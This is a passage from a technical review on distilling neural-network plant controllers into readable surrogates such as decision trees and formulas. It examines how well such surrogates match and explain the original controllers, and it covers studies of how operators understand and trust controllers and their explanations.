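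The tree also based its decisions mainly on how equipment was connected inside the substations, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may generalize poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. The agreement score does not measure this risk, because it covers only the conditions in the test data.

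### One wrong action that loses everything

Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme example with two policies. A small version of it has a corridor of 19 cells, numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. The controller starts in cell 0 and has 30 moves. A side door in cell −8 leads to a reward of 30 points, cell 9 gives 29.5, and cell −9 gives nothing.

The teacher walks left to cell −8 and goes through the door. If it starts a little to the right of the middle, it still walks left, because it has time to reach the larger reward. Now compare two copies:

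| Policy | Cells in which it agrees with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19 of 19 | 30 |
| Always go left | 18 of 19 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 19 | 29.5 |

The policy that always goes left differs from the teacher only in cell −8, where it walks past the door. In a longer corridor, its agreement with the teacher would approach 100 percent, but it would still earn nothing. The policy that always goes right differs from the teacher in almost every cell but earns 98 percent of the teacher's return.

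Value-weighted error ranks the two correctly. Going left loses no points until cell −8, where it loses all 30. Going right loses no points until the last move, which loses half a point, because before that move the teacher could still turn round and reach the door in time. In a reactor, the door could correspond to the one minute in which the controller has to stop the feed to prevent a runaway reaction. The example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often one occurs in real plants.

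### How small errors grow in a closed loop

Two surrogates with the same action error can have different effects on the cooled tank. Suppose one always opens the valve 2 percentage points less than the network does. Near the setpoint, the network opens the valve 8 points further for each kelvin the tank warms, so the tank settles 0.25 K warmer than under the network. If the other surrogate alternates between 2 points too high and 2 points too low, its errors mostly cancel out in the temperature, but the valve never stops moving.

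Errors in one direction may have contributed to a much larger failure in a robot. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) distilled a 12-layer neural network for controlling a robot arm into an 8-layer network. On 600 recorded trajectories, the smaller network predicted the gripper's actions 99.6 percent as accurately as the original, and the direction of movement equally well. Jia then tested both networks in a simulator on putting an aubergine into a basket. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 trials and the smaller network in none.

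In the 24 trials that Jia recorded in detail, the smaller network moved the aubergine 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket. In four trials chosen for closer study, it commanded less upward movement than the original, especially towards the end. Correcting only the vertical commands did not help, so the fault was not limited to them.

The recorded-data scores failed to reveal the problem partly because they compared each network with the recorded actions, and two networks can be equally accurate on such a test but make different mistakes. More training on recorded data did not help. Jia then replaced half of the training data with the original network's successful runs in the test simulator, and the smaller network succeeded in 18 of 36 new trials, compared with 17 for the original. The surrogate here was a neural network, but a tree or formula fitted only to recorded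 data could fail in the same way.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some control problems with continuous actions, such as valve positions, any smooth, deterministic copy fitted only to the expert's recorded runs will do much worse in operation. Its error there exceeds the error achievable on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This happens even if the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert.

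The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which plant produced them. Each expert stabilizes its own plant but would destabilize the other. A copy that imitates the recorded actions well therefore destabilizes one of the plants, and small errors then grow at every step.

The result applies to linear laws and most short formulas, because they are smooth and involve no randomness. It does not cover trees with fixed actions, because their output jumps, but such trees may still be unsafe. The result also describes a worst case and assumes that the engineer knows neither the plant's equations nor what the expert would do in new states. With DAgger, the engineer can query the network in new states. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the recordings cover the possible states widely enough,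 which supports adding noise while recording.

### How close would be close enough

Close agreement can guarantee safe behaviour under stricter conditions. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives such conditions for neural networks that copy model predictive control (MPC). The copy's action must stay within ε of the teacher's in every permitted state, so a small average error is not enough.

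Let *B* be the most that one unit of action can change the next state, and let *L* be the most by which the plant can multiply an existing difference in one step. After *n* steps, the plant can differ from the teacher's prediction by at most

*B*·ε·(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

Suppose a valve error of 2 percentage points changes the tank's temperature by at most 0.1 K a minute. If *L* is 0.9, the resulting differences shrink over time and their total never exceeds 1 K. If *L* is 1.1, as it might be close to a runaway reaction, the total could reach 1.6 K after 10 minutes and 16 K after 30, so fidelity that is harmless in the first plant is dangerous in this one.

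Alsmeier and colleagues design the teacher to tolerate these differences by planning with a safety margin. Any copy whose error stays below ε then keeps the plant within its limits and close to its target. In a simulated stirred-tank reactor with four state variables, the copy reproduced the teacher's behaviour.

The same guarantee could apply to a tree or formula, but somebody would have to prove that its error stays below ε everywhere. Alsmeier and colleagues prove this using limits on how fast the controllers' outputs can change between training points, a method that would not work directly for a tree whose output jumps. The larger obstacle is that a teacher network from ordinary reinforcement learning has no proven tolerance for errors, so it has no guarantee that could extend to the surrogate.

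### A stepped tree that never settles

The four-part tree for the cooled tank opens the valve to 61 percent just above the setpoint and to 39 percent just below it. Suppose the tank holds its temperature with the valve 50 percent open, and each additional percentage point cools it by 0.05 K a minute, while each point less warms it by the same amount. The table starts with the tank 0.3 K above its setpoint.

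| Minute | Tree: temperature error | Tree: valve | Network: temperature error | Network: valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 K | 61% | +0.30 K | 52% |
| 1 | −0.25 K | 39% | +0.18 K | 51% |
| 2 | +0.30 K | 61% | +0.11 K | 51% |
| 3 | −0.25 K | 39% | +0.06 K | 51% |

The tank settles at its setpoint under the network, but under the tree it repeats the same two-minute pattern forever, which control engineers call a *limit cycle*. This hardly affects the return, since the average penalty is only about 0.08 a minute, but the valve moves by 22 percentage points every minute, or 1,440 times a day.

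If the valve takes two minutes longer to affect the temperature, the cycle grows to about 1.4 K on either side of the setpoint, with a period of ten minutes. Under the network, the temperature still settles after a series of shrinking swings.

Comparing actions on recorded states cannot reveal a limit cycle. When Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree and network the same recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the network's. The rapid switching appeared only when each controlled the pole on its own.

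*Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in a neural controller that switches equipment on and off. The controller's scores for competing actions were nearly equal most of the time, so slightly different measurements were enough to change the action.

For a tree, the equivalent is the distance between the current measurement and the nearest threshold. The tank's tree has a threshold at the setpoint, where the tank should spend most of its time. An engineer could add a middle leaf that opens the valve to 50 percent between −1.5 and 1.5 K. The tank would then settle in mild weather, but in warm weather, when it needed the valve 60 percent open, it would cycle around the 1.5 K threshold.

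### Formulas that fail in a slightly different simulator

Cyranka and colleagues examined whether controllers with similar returns in one simulator also perform alike in another, using the pendulum that has to swing up and balance. Both simulators approximate the same physical pendulum and calculate its motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, but they use different *numerical integrators*, the rules for calculating each step. The training simulator first updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the angle (semi-implicit Euler). The other simulator uses the old velocity to update the angle (explicit Euler).

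Besides their own network and formulas, they tested a formula that other researchers had published:

torque = −7.08·sin θ − (13.39·sin θ + 3.12·ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

As before, θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The table shows mean returns over 100 runs, where 0 is the best possible return.

| Controller | Training integrator | Other integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | −149 | −138 |
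| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

In the training simulator, the published formula and the network had indistinguishable average returns. With the other integrator, the network did slightly better than before, while the formula's penalty was almost five times as large. From the same starting positions, changing the integrator altered the network's return by an average of 18 points and the published formula's by 577.

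Dividing by cos θ may be part of the problem, because the formula outputs extreme torques when the pendulum is close to horizontal. But it cannot be the full explanation, since Cyranka and colleagues' own formulas also got much worse, even though they do not divide by any measurement.

This experiment tests controllers with similar returns rather than similar actions, so it bears indirectly on fidelity. The published formula came from a method that trains on the reward, and the other two controllers had their constants tuned on the return after the initial copying. If even a matching return does not carry over to a slightly different simulator, matching actions in the original simulator are also weak evidence of how a controller will behave in the new one.

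The researchers then used CMA-ES to search for the starting positions that led to the worst 1,000-step runs. In the training simulator, the worst returns they found were −426 for the teacher network, −874 for the published formula, and −9,870 for one of their own formulas.

The last figure probably comes from a pendulum that the search found and that never started moving. A pendulum hanging straight down at rest loses π², or about 9.87 points, at every step, which adds up to 9,870, and the researchers' own formulas give zero torque in exactly that position. On a real machine, a small disturbance would free it, because near the bottom these formulas push in the direction of motion. The published formula's worst run with the other integrator, −5,391, is more worrying because the pendulum can keep moving indefinitely without ever balancing.

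Cyranka and colleagues proved that such endless motion exists. A simulation alone cannot show this, because rounding errors might create a false repeating pattern, so they used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value. They proved that an exact repeating orbit lies very close to the one the computer had found. In the orbit for the published formula with the other integrator, the pendulum endlessly makes a full turn every 28 steps (1.4 seconds).

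They proved that similar orbits exist for this formula with both integrators at four smaller time steps, down to 0.001 seconds. The pendulum loses reward at every step, so the return falls without limit as the run continues. For the formula tuned by gradient, they proved that an endless orbit exists even in the training simulator. Smaller steps approximate continuous motion more closely, which suggests that a real pendulum could behave the same way, but the proofs apply only to the simulated versions.

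The study covers only two small problems, and the network also performed badly in some runs. On the second problem, where a cart must swing up a pole, changing the integrator lowered the network's mean return only from 383 to 381, while a formula's fell from 334 to 220. But in a further test, the researchers halved the time step and searched for the worst 2,000-step runs, using a score that also penalized speed. With the semi-implicit integrator, the network's worst score was −396,075 and the formula's was −11,204.

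Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The averages fit this, but the worst runs do not always, and two problems are too few to confirm it. Their results are much stronger evidence that a controller with a good average return can still have very bad runs.

### Identical behaviour until conditions change

Even perfect agreement may hold only under the conditions tested. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the best controller for a simulated taxi, which has to complete jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, a program that explores every state a controller can reach, they proved that 82 of the networks behaved identically when the taxi had five jobs, and that all 82 always completed them.

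They then gave five of these networks more jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing all of them.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The controller that the five networks had copied still completed all its jobs when there were ten jobs. No test with five jobs could have distinguished the networks, because they took the same action in every state they reached. A plant could have the same problem when it changes to a new product or has an unusually hot summer.

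### Matching the network but missing its advantage

Eshbaugh measured how much of a network's advantage a close copy keeps. One test used a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. But against the actual costs, the R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate failed to capture the part of the network's behaviour that made it more accurate than a linear model.

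That does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the direct linear model. If the network's errors had been unrelated to its inputs, the two linear models would have been nearly the same. The surrogate probably also copied some of the network's systematic errors.

In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. Despite this similar fidelity, the surrogate's price predictions were clearly less accurate than the network's in middle-income areas but more accurate in high-income ones.

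These experiments are about prediction, where an error does not change the next input. They are therefore only indirect evidence about controllers.

### Tests for a surrogate before anyone relies on it

The most basic test is to let the surrogate control a simulated plant. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) gives a procedure with a statistical guarantee:

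1. Draw many starting states at random and run the surrogate from each.
2. At every state it reaches, calculate what the teacher would have done.
3. Count the run as a success only if the difference stays below a fixed limit at every step.
4. Use the share of successful runs to calculate a lower bound on the true probability of success.

The last step uses Hoeffding's inequality. With *p* runs and 95 percent confidence, the true probability of success is at least the observed share of successes minus √(3/(2*p*)). If all 1,000 runs succeed, it is at least 96 percent. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) uses this kind of test for a neural copy of a power tool's controller, because single-step accuracy does not capture how errors can accumulate. Far fewer runs can expose a serious fault, and in Jia's experiment 24 trials separated the two networks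 completely.

Passing this test proves the plant safe only if the plant can tolerate differences up to the limit. The 2018 method builds that tolerance into the teacher. For an ordinary network, engineers should also check the temperatures, pressures and valve movements in each run.

Runs from random starting states include few upsets, so engineers have to add them deliberately. For the cooled tank, they could start some runs with a batch of hot feed, a stuck valve or a faulty temperature sensor, and report the results for each type of upset separately. They should also vary the simulator, including its integrator, time step and uncertain plant properties such as the heat of reaction.

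A worst-case search looks for the starting states and disturbances that do the most damage. CMA-ES can run this search with any controller and simulator, but it may miss dangerous cases. A solver can rule them out when the surrogate is a tree and the plant's equations are simple enough, as in the simplified Pong game of Bastani and colleagues. Engineers should run the same search on the network where they can, because a fault in the surrogate may not come from the network.

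All of these results stop applying when engineers retrain the network. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that, in a typical training run on Atari games, a single update to a DQN network changed its preferred action in about 10 percent of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update also changes the network's output in states outside the training batch. If a surrogate agreed with the old network in 98 percent of states and one update changes the network's action in 10 percent, agreement falls to between 88 and 92 percent.

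Many of these changes may be between actions that are almost equally good, and a plant controller may change less than an Atari player. But engineers cannot tell from the size of the update whether it changed the action in a critical state. If they use the surrogate to explain the network, they need to measure its fidelity again after every retraining and refit it if necessary. If the surrogate runs the plant alone, retraining the network does not affect the plant until they distil a new surrogate, which then needs the full set of tests.

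## Whether operators understand and rightly trust a surrogate

An operator can read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about what the network will do. For example, when the cooled tank is 0.5 K above its setpoint, the four-part tree gives a valve opening of 61 percent, but the network opens the valve to 54 percent. Even an operator who correctly expects 54 percent may not know whether that setting is good or whether to take over.

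Studies of operators have to separate three outcomes: predicting the surrogate's action, predicting the running controller's action, and relying on the running controller when that is warranted. The first two are the same if the surrogate runs the plant, but not if it only explains a network that does. Suppose a surrogate tree and the network it explains both choose among a few fixed valve settings. The operator reads the tree correctly 90 percent of the time, and the tree agrees with the network in 95 percent of states. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the operator predicts the network's action correctly about 86 percent of the time. If agreement falls to 60 percent during an upset, the operator is right a little more than half the time, even when reading the tree as well as before.

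*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with the controller's actual performance. An operator's average level of trust is not enough to determine whether it is calibrated. Suppose a controller acts correctly in 90 of 100 situations. One operator takes over in ten situations chosen at random, and another takes over in exactly the ten where the controller would fail. Both rely on the controller 90 percent of the time, but the first misses about nine of the ten failures and intervenes unnecessarily about nine times.

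### Working out a controller's action by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three controllers for the cart-pole problem: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. To use a rule list, the reader checks each test in order and takes the action given by the first one that is true. Calculating the original network's actions by hand would have been too laborious, so the researchers removed its nonlinear functions and simplified its weights. Participants worked out each controller's action in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable it was.

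Participants rated the tree and the rule list well above the simplified network and worked faster with both. Although only 15 people took part, the differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

This supports the claim that people find small trees easier to use than networks, but the paper reports ratings and times, not how many predictions were right. The researchers had also trained the tree and the list directly on the reward, so participants saw the actual controllers rather than surrogates that could differ from them. Being easy to follow also doesn't make a controller good. The rule list's average return was 414 out of 500, compared with 499.5 for the tree, and participants could not have discovered this by working through five states.

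Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, did measure whether people's predictions were right. They recruited 231 people online and showed each of them a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. Participants then watched four short clips, chose what the car would do next from five options and stated their confidence. They answered the same questions again with an explanation of the car's policy in one of four formats:

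- a decision tree,
- a written description,
- a simplified, indented version of such a description, or
- a program made of if-else statements.

The tree was the car's actual policy, and the other formats described the same rules.

The main score was a participant's total with the explanation minus their total without it. Each correct answer added between 0.2 and 1 point to the total, depending on the participant's confidence, and each wrong answer subtracted points on the same scale. For example, someone who gave two right and two wrong answers without the explanation, all at a confidence of 0.6, had a first total of 0. If they then gave four right answers at 0.8 with the explanation, their second total was 3.2, giving a score of 3.2.

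People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and those with the program scored 1.4 points higher. After adjusting for differences in background, the researchers also found that people with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, so choosing an explanation by these ratings would have led to worse predictions.

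The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computer science experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Plant operators know their process well but may have no programming background, so a company should test explanations on its own operators and ask them for predictions as well as opinions.

Participants found the program much harder to use than the tree, although both contained the same rules. Automatic measures of simplicity, such as the program size Kohler and colleagues used, can miss such differences.

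First impressions also mattered, but less. In the opening video, half of the participants saw the car reach the finish line and half saw it crash, with the same policy driving in both cases. Those who saw it succeed had a better attitude towards the explanation, but the researchers found no effect on predictions or trust.

### A distilled tree with unnamed inputs

Unlike the previous two studies, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used a tree distilled from a network. The researchers trained networks to play the Atari game MsPacman and used part of each network to reduce the screen images to 16 numbers. They then fitted surrogates to the networks' actions over 1,000 games. The tree distilled from the PPO network earned almost exactly the same return as the network.

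In the human study, 50 people received this tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. After the fourth question, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would fully rely on them).

The paper describes the trust measurement in two ways. According to the methods section, participants watched paired clips of the original network and the surrogate playing the game, and rated their trust in each. The experiments section mentions only a rating of the tree after the four questions, and the paper never compares trust in the two controllers, so participants probably rated only the tree. Either way, the study did not test calibrated trust, because participants never had to decide when to rely on a controller and when to overrule it. The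 study also did not ask them to predict the network's actions.

Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust, but the evidence is thin. They present the answers, times and ratings as charts and report no averages or statistical tests in the text. Each participant answered only four questions, so individual accuracy had to be a multiple of 25 percent. The study also didn't compare the tree with another explanation, so even a high score would not show that a tree works better than, say, a written description.

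The published questions also do not seem to fit the published tree. The tree's first test asks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of these values are in the thousands, while the feature values in the paper's worked examples for MsPacman are all below 13. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree. The researchers also cut the printed tree to three levels to make it legible, but measured return and fidelity on the full tree. If participants used the printed version, they were predicting a smaller controller than the one that matched the network's return.

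The study also shows that people can follow a tree without understanding it. A participant can check whether feature 13 is above a threshold without knowing whether it relates to a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit. A language model turned one path through the tree into ordinary sentences, but they only restate that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The researchers also distilled a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft. That tree tests quantities such as vertical speed and rotation, so a reader can judge whether firing the main engine makes sense. An operator can likewise judge a tree that tests a plant's temperatures and flows, but not one that tests numbers a neural network has extracted from camera images.

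### Explanations that do not match the model

The two experiments closest to the case of a mismatched surrogate are both from 2019. They concern classifiers, so a wrong decision did not affect the next case as it would in a plant.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid responses. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labelled them again with suggestions from one of three classifiers, which were right 97, 76 and 3 percent of the time. Some participants saw no explanation. For others, the program highlighted four words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random.

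The researchers checked the fidelity of the explanations by giving the classifier only the four highlighted words. With the faithful explanations, its label matched the original at least 97 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 77 percent for random words and about half for guessing.

They measured trust with a questionnaire and by observing participants' behaviour. The last column of the table shows how often participants changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

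| Classifier's accuracy | Explanation | Reported trust | Followed the classifier into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |

The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on reported trust, which was about 2 for the worst classifier whatever the explanation. Random explanations reduced trust in the middle classifier, so people did notice poor explanations to some extent. With the best classifier, participants who saw faithful explanations reported less trust than those who saw none, but they were six times as likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. Faithful explanations can therefore make people rely too much on a model.

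That result is fragile, because the best classifier made at most about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their measure of behaviour as highly variable and in need of validation. They also conclude that good explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong almost every time, and participants had already judged every tweet for themselves. Operators usually have to notice less frequent errors without having judged each case first.

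Participants also misjudged how predictable the classifiers were. The worst classifier nearly always gave the opposite label to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted both equally easily. Yet participants rated the worst one much less predictable. An operator who calls a controller unpredictable may mean only that it performs badly.

*How do I fool you?* tested explanations designed to mislead people about a model that advises judges on whether to release defendants on bail. The researchers first asked 47 law students which information such a model should and should not use. Nearly all the students objected to race and gender, and the information they most often wanted included was earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

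In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
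| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, but the share of students who would deploy the model ranged from 10 to 88 percent. Their written reasons confirmed that they were mainly looking for race and gender. Each group had about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The students were misled despite the fidelity scores because other information in the records could stand in for race and gender.

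Engineers who distil a plant controller could mislead operators by accident. If several surrogates match the network equally well, an engineer may choose the one that looks most sensible. For example, the network might use a flow meter that operators know to be unreliable, while the decision tree chosen as its surrogate uses pump power instead. Operators would then approve the network because the tree leaves out the input they would have objected to.

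Letting people explore a model may help them judge whether to trust it. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, but the approach suits plants, where engineers can test a network on invented states, as Bezold and colleagues did.

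In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019, only two of which varied explanation fidelity. One of the two found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebos. Of the 17 studies that included explanations, only three measured trust in the explanation as well as in the model. Many of the 21 studies concerned recommendations or social media feeds, where a mistake has minor consequences.

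### Knowing when to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, came closer to testing calibrated trust. They proposed showing people what a controller does in critical states, since the choice of action matters little elsewhere. They call a state critical if the value Q of the best action exceeds the average Q of all actions by more than a set amount. VIPER weights states similarly, but by comparing the value of the controller's usual behaviour with that of the worst action.

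Someone who has seen these states can decide when to take over. When they think the action matters, they should leave the controller in charge if they have seen it act correctly in a similar state. They should take over if it chose the wrong action there or does not treat the state as critical.

The researchers tested this with 72 people and the game Pong. One group read only that the controller wins 95 percent of its games. Each of the other five groups saw a small set of critical states in which

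- everything was correct,
- an important state was missing,
- one state was clearly not critical,
- one state was only weakly critical, or
- the controller moved the wrong way in one state.

Participants first said whether the choice of action mattered in each of six game states. They then saw the same states again and said whether they would take control. In two of the states, the ball was about to reach the paddle, so the choice did matter.

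Seeing a wrong action had a strong effect on participants, who trusted the controller less, were less willing to deploy it and took control more often. Participants who saw a set with a critical state missing took control slightly more often than those who saw a correct set, but the difference could be due to chance, and their stated trust was no lower. This matters for surrogates because a tree fitted to ordinary operation may have no branch for a rare upset, and operators are more likely to notice a bad rule than a missing one.

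Participants also intervened too much. In the two states that mattered, almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour chose to take control. People who knew only the win rate did so somewhat more often, so seeing the critical states may have helped a little. In a plant, an unnecessary takeover can lose the energy savings the owner installed the network to get, or even cause an upset. But the participants only answered questions about still images, and the researchers had constructed the sets of critical states to contain particular faults. The experiment therefore shows how people react to such faults, but it doesn't show how they would supervise a real controller.

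Engineers who use this method should take both the critical states and the actions from the network that runs the plant, rather than from its surrogate. The calculation needs only the network's outputs, so the network does not have to be readable. If the surrogate supplied the actions, a mistake in it would make operators distrust a network that acts correctly. It would be more dangerous if the surrogate handled an emergency that the network could not, because operators who saw this would leave the network in control.

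### Operators in process plants

Most research with real operators has been on systems that advise people rather than control the plant. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025. The project's 15 partners developed explanations for forecasts, for warnings about unusual sensor readings and for visual inspection of electronics, and tested prototypes with users.

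The guidebook reports that operators often do not distinguish a model from the program that explains it, though designers do. An operator who sees a surrogate give a wrong valve position may therefore conclude that the network is faulty, or may trust the network because the surrogate seems sensible. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and its explanation separately. It presents this finding as a lesson from the project's design work and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the confusion is.

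The project also found that operators think in terms of causes, while common explanation methods rely on correlations. A distilled tree also relies on correlations, so it may not help an operator who wants to know how pump power affects the temperature.

Power plant operators who tried a dashboard for unusual readings wanted the software only to alert them and leave the decisions to them. They also preferred to open the dashboard when needed rather than have it always on display. They could not approve every action of a network that moves valves each minute, so they might be wary of it from the start. But they were judging a warning system, and they may view automatic control differently, since they already let PID loops move valves.

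*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg et al., 2025) describes how operators helped design an interface for a pulp mill. The software predicts how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, will remain in the pulp. An operator's adjustments take hours to have an effect, so operators must wait hours to find out whether the software's advice was good. This delay makes it hard to learn from experience alone how much to trust the software.

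The researchers began by interviewing five control-room operators, who had already used a forecast that came with explanations, without success. The operators wanted short, direct messages and a system that could answer an objection with its own suggestion, as a colleague would. They also wanted to see that it learned from their feedback. These requirements are useful for a display, but the interviews did not measure whether an explanation helped anyone predict the software or rely on it at the right times.

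Drawing on earlier research, Hashmati and colleagues argue that operators need explanations of single outputs, while explanations of a whole model are more useful to its developers. If that is right, engineers should study the full surrogate during design reviews, and operators should see only the rule that currently applies. A decision tree suits this well, because each action depends on only one path through it.

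None of these studies showed plant operators a distilled surrogate while another controller ran the plant. The evidence for using a surrogate to explain a controller to operators is therefore indirect, and comes from games, simulated driving, classifiers and advisory software. A direct test would put a network in control of a simulated plant and give some operators an accurate surrogate, some a less accurate one and some none. It would include upsets in which the network acts wrongly and others in which only the surrogate is wrong. Researchers would ask operators to predict the valve positions, then count how many network failures the operators caught and how often they took over unnecessarily.

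### Dealing with a mismatch

The simplest solution is to let the surrogate run the plant. Operators then see the rule that moves the valves, and it no longer matters whether they distinguish a controller from its explanation. The surrogate may perform worse than the original policy, but an owner may reasonably accept a small loss for a controller that the staff can check and repair. Operators still have to learn where the tree works badly. In the tweet experiment, people accepted an accurate classifier's mistakes even though its explanations were faithful, and something similar could happen with a readable controller that is usually right.

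If the network stays in control, a program can calculate the network's and the surrogate's actions at every step and warn the operator when they differ by more than a set limit. This works only if the surrogate is accurate where the plant spends most of its time. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the cooled tank's four-part tree would trigger the warning whenever the tank was within about 0.75 K of its setpoint, where it is nearly all the time. The linear law 50 + 8*e* would trigger it only when the tank was more than about 3.9 K from the setpoint.

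The wording of the warning also matters. When the surrogate and the network disagree, the explanation is inaccurate at that moment, but the network is not necessarily making a mistake. Operators who miss this distinction could easily read "controllers disagree" as a reason to take over, so a message such as "explanation not valid at this temperature" would be safer. The EXPLAIN Project suggests that showing explanations on a separate screen can reduce confusion, but warns that the extra screen also competes for the operator's attention.

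Operators would also learn to ignore warnings that came too often. At one decision a minute, even 98 percent agreement would mean about 29 warnings a day. Engineers could show operators only the disagreements in critical states and record the rest for their own use. Operators would sometimes see a slightly wrong valve position without a warning, which is acceptable only if the display shows the usual error. Filtering also depends on the network's estimates of Q, which may be poor in rare upsets.

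The third option is to show the explanation only where engineers have tested it and leave the display blank elsewhere. For the tank, the operator would see 50 + 8*e* within 2 K of the setpoint, nothing from 2 to 5 K above it, and 69 + 2.4*e* from 5 to 7 K above it. The tweet experiment gives some support for leaving gaps. With the 76 percent classifier, people who saw no explanation reported as much trust as those who saw a faithful one, while random explanations reduced trust. With the best classifier, people who saw no explanation were the least likely to follow its wrong predictions.

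This option fits the evidence better than constant warnings do, because operators do not have to interpret a disagreement between two controllers. However, the blank areas will tend to be the unusual conditions in which an operator most wants an explanation. Engineers can reduce the blank areas by simulating upsets and fitting separate local laws to those states.

They can also fill some of the gaps with records of what the network did in similar situations. These records show the network's own actions, so they don't depend on how well a surrogate imitates it. Operators at the power plant found comparisons with past events very helpful, especially when the display linked them to logbook entries. In a prototype for an ore-processing plant, however, old trends drawn over the current readings could confuse users, so the two should appear side by side. For a new kind of upset there is no such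 record, and the operator has to judge the network by how the temperatures and pressures are changing.
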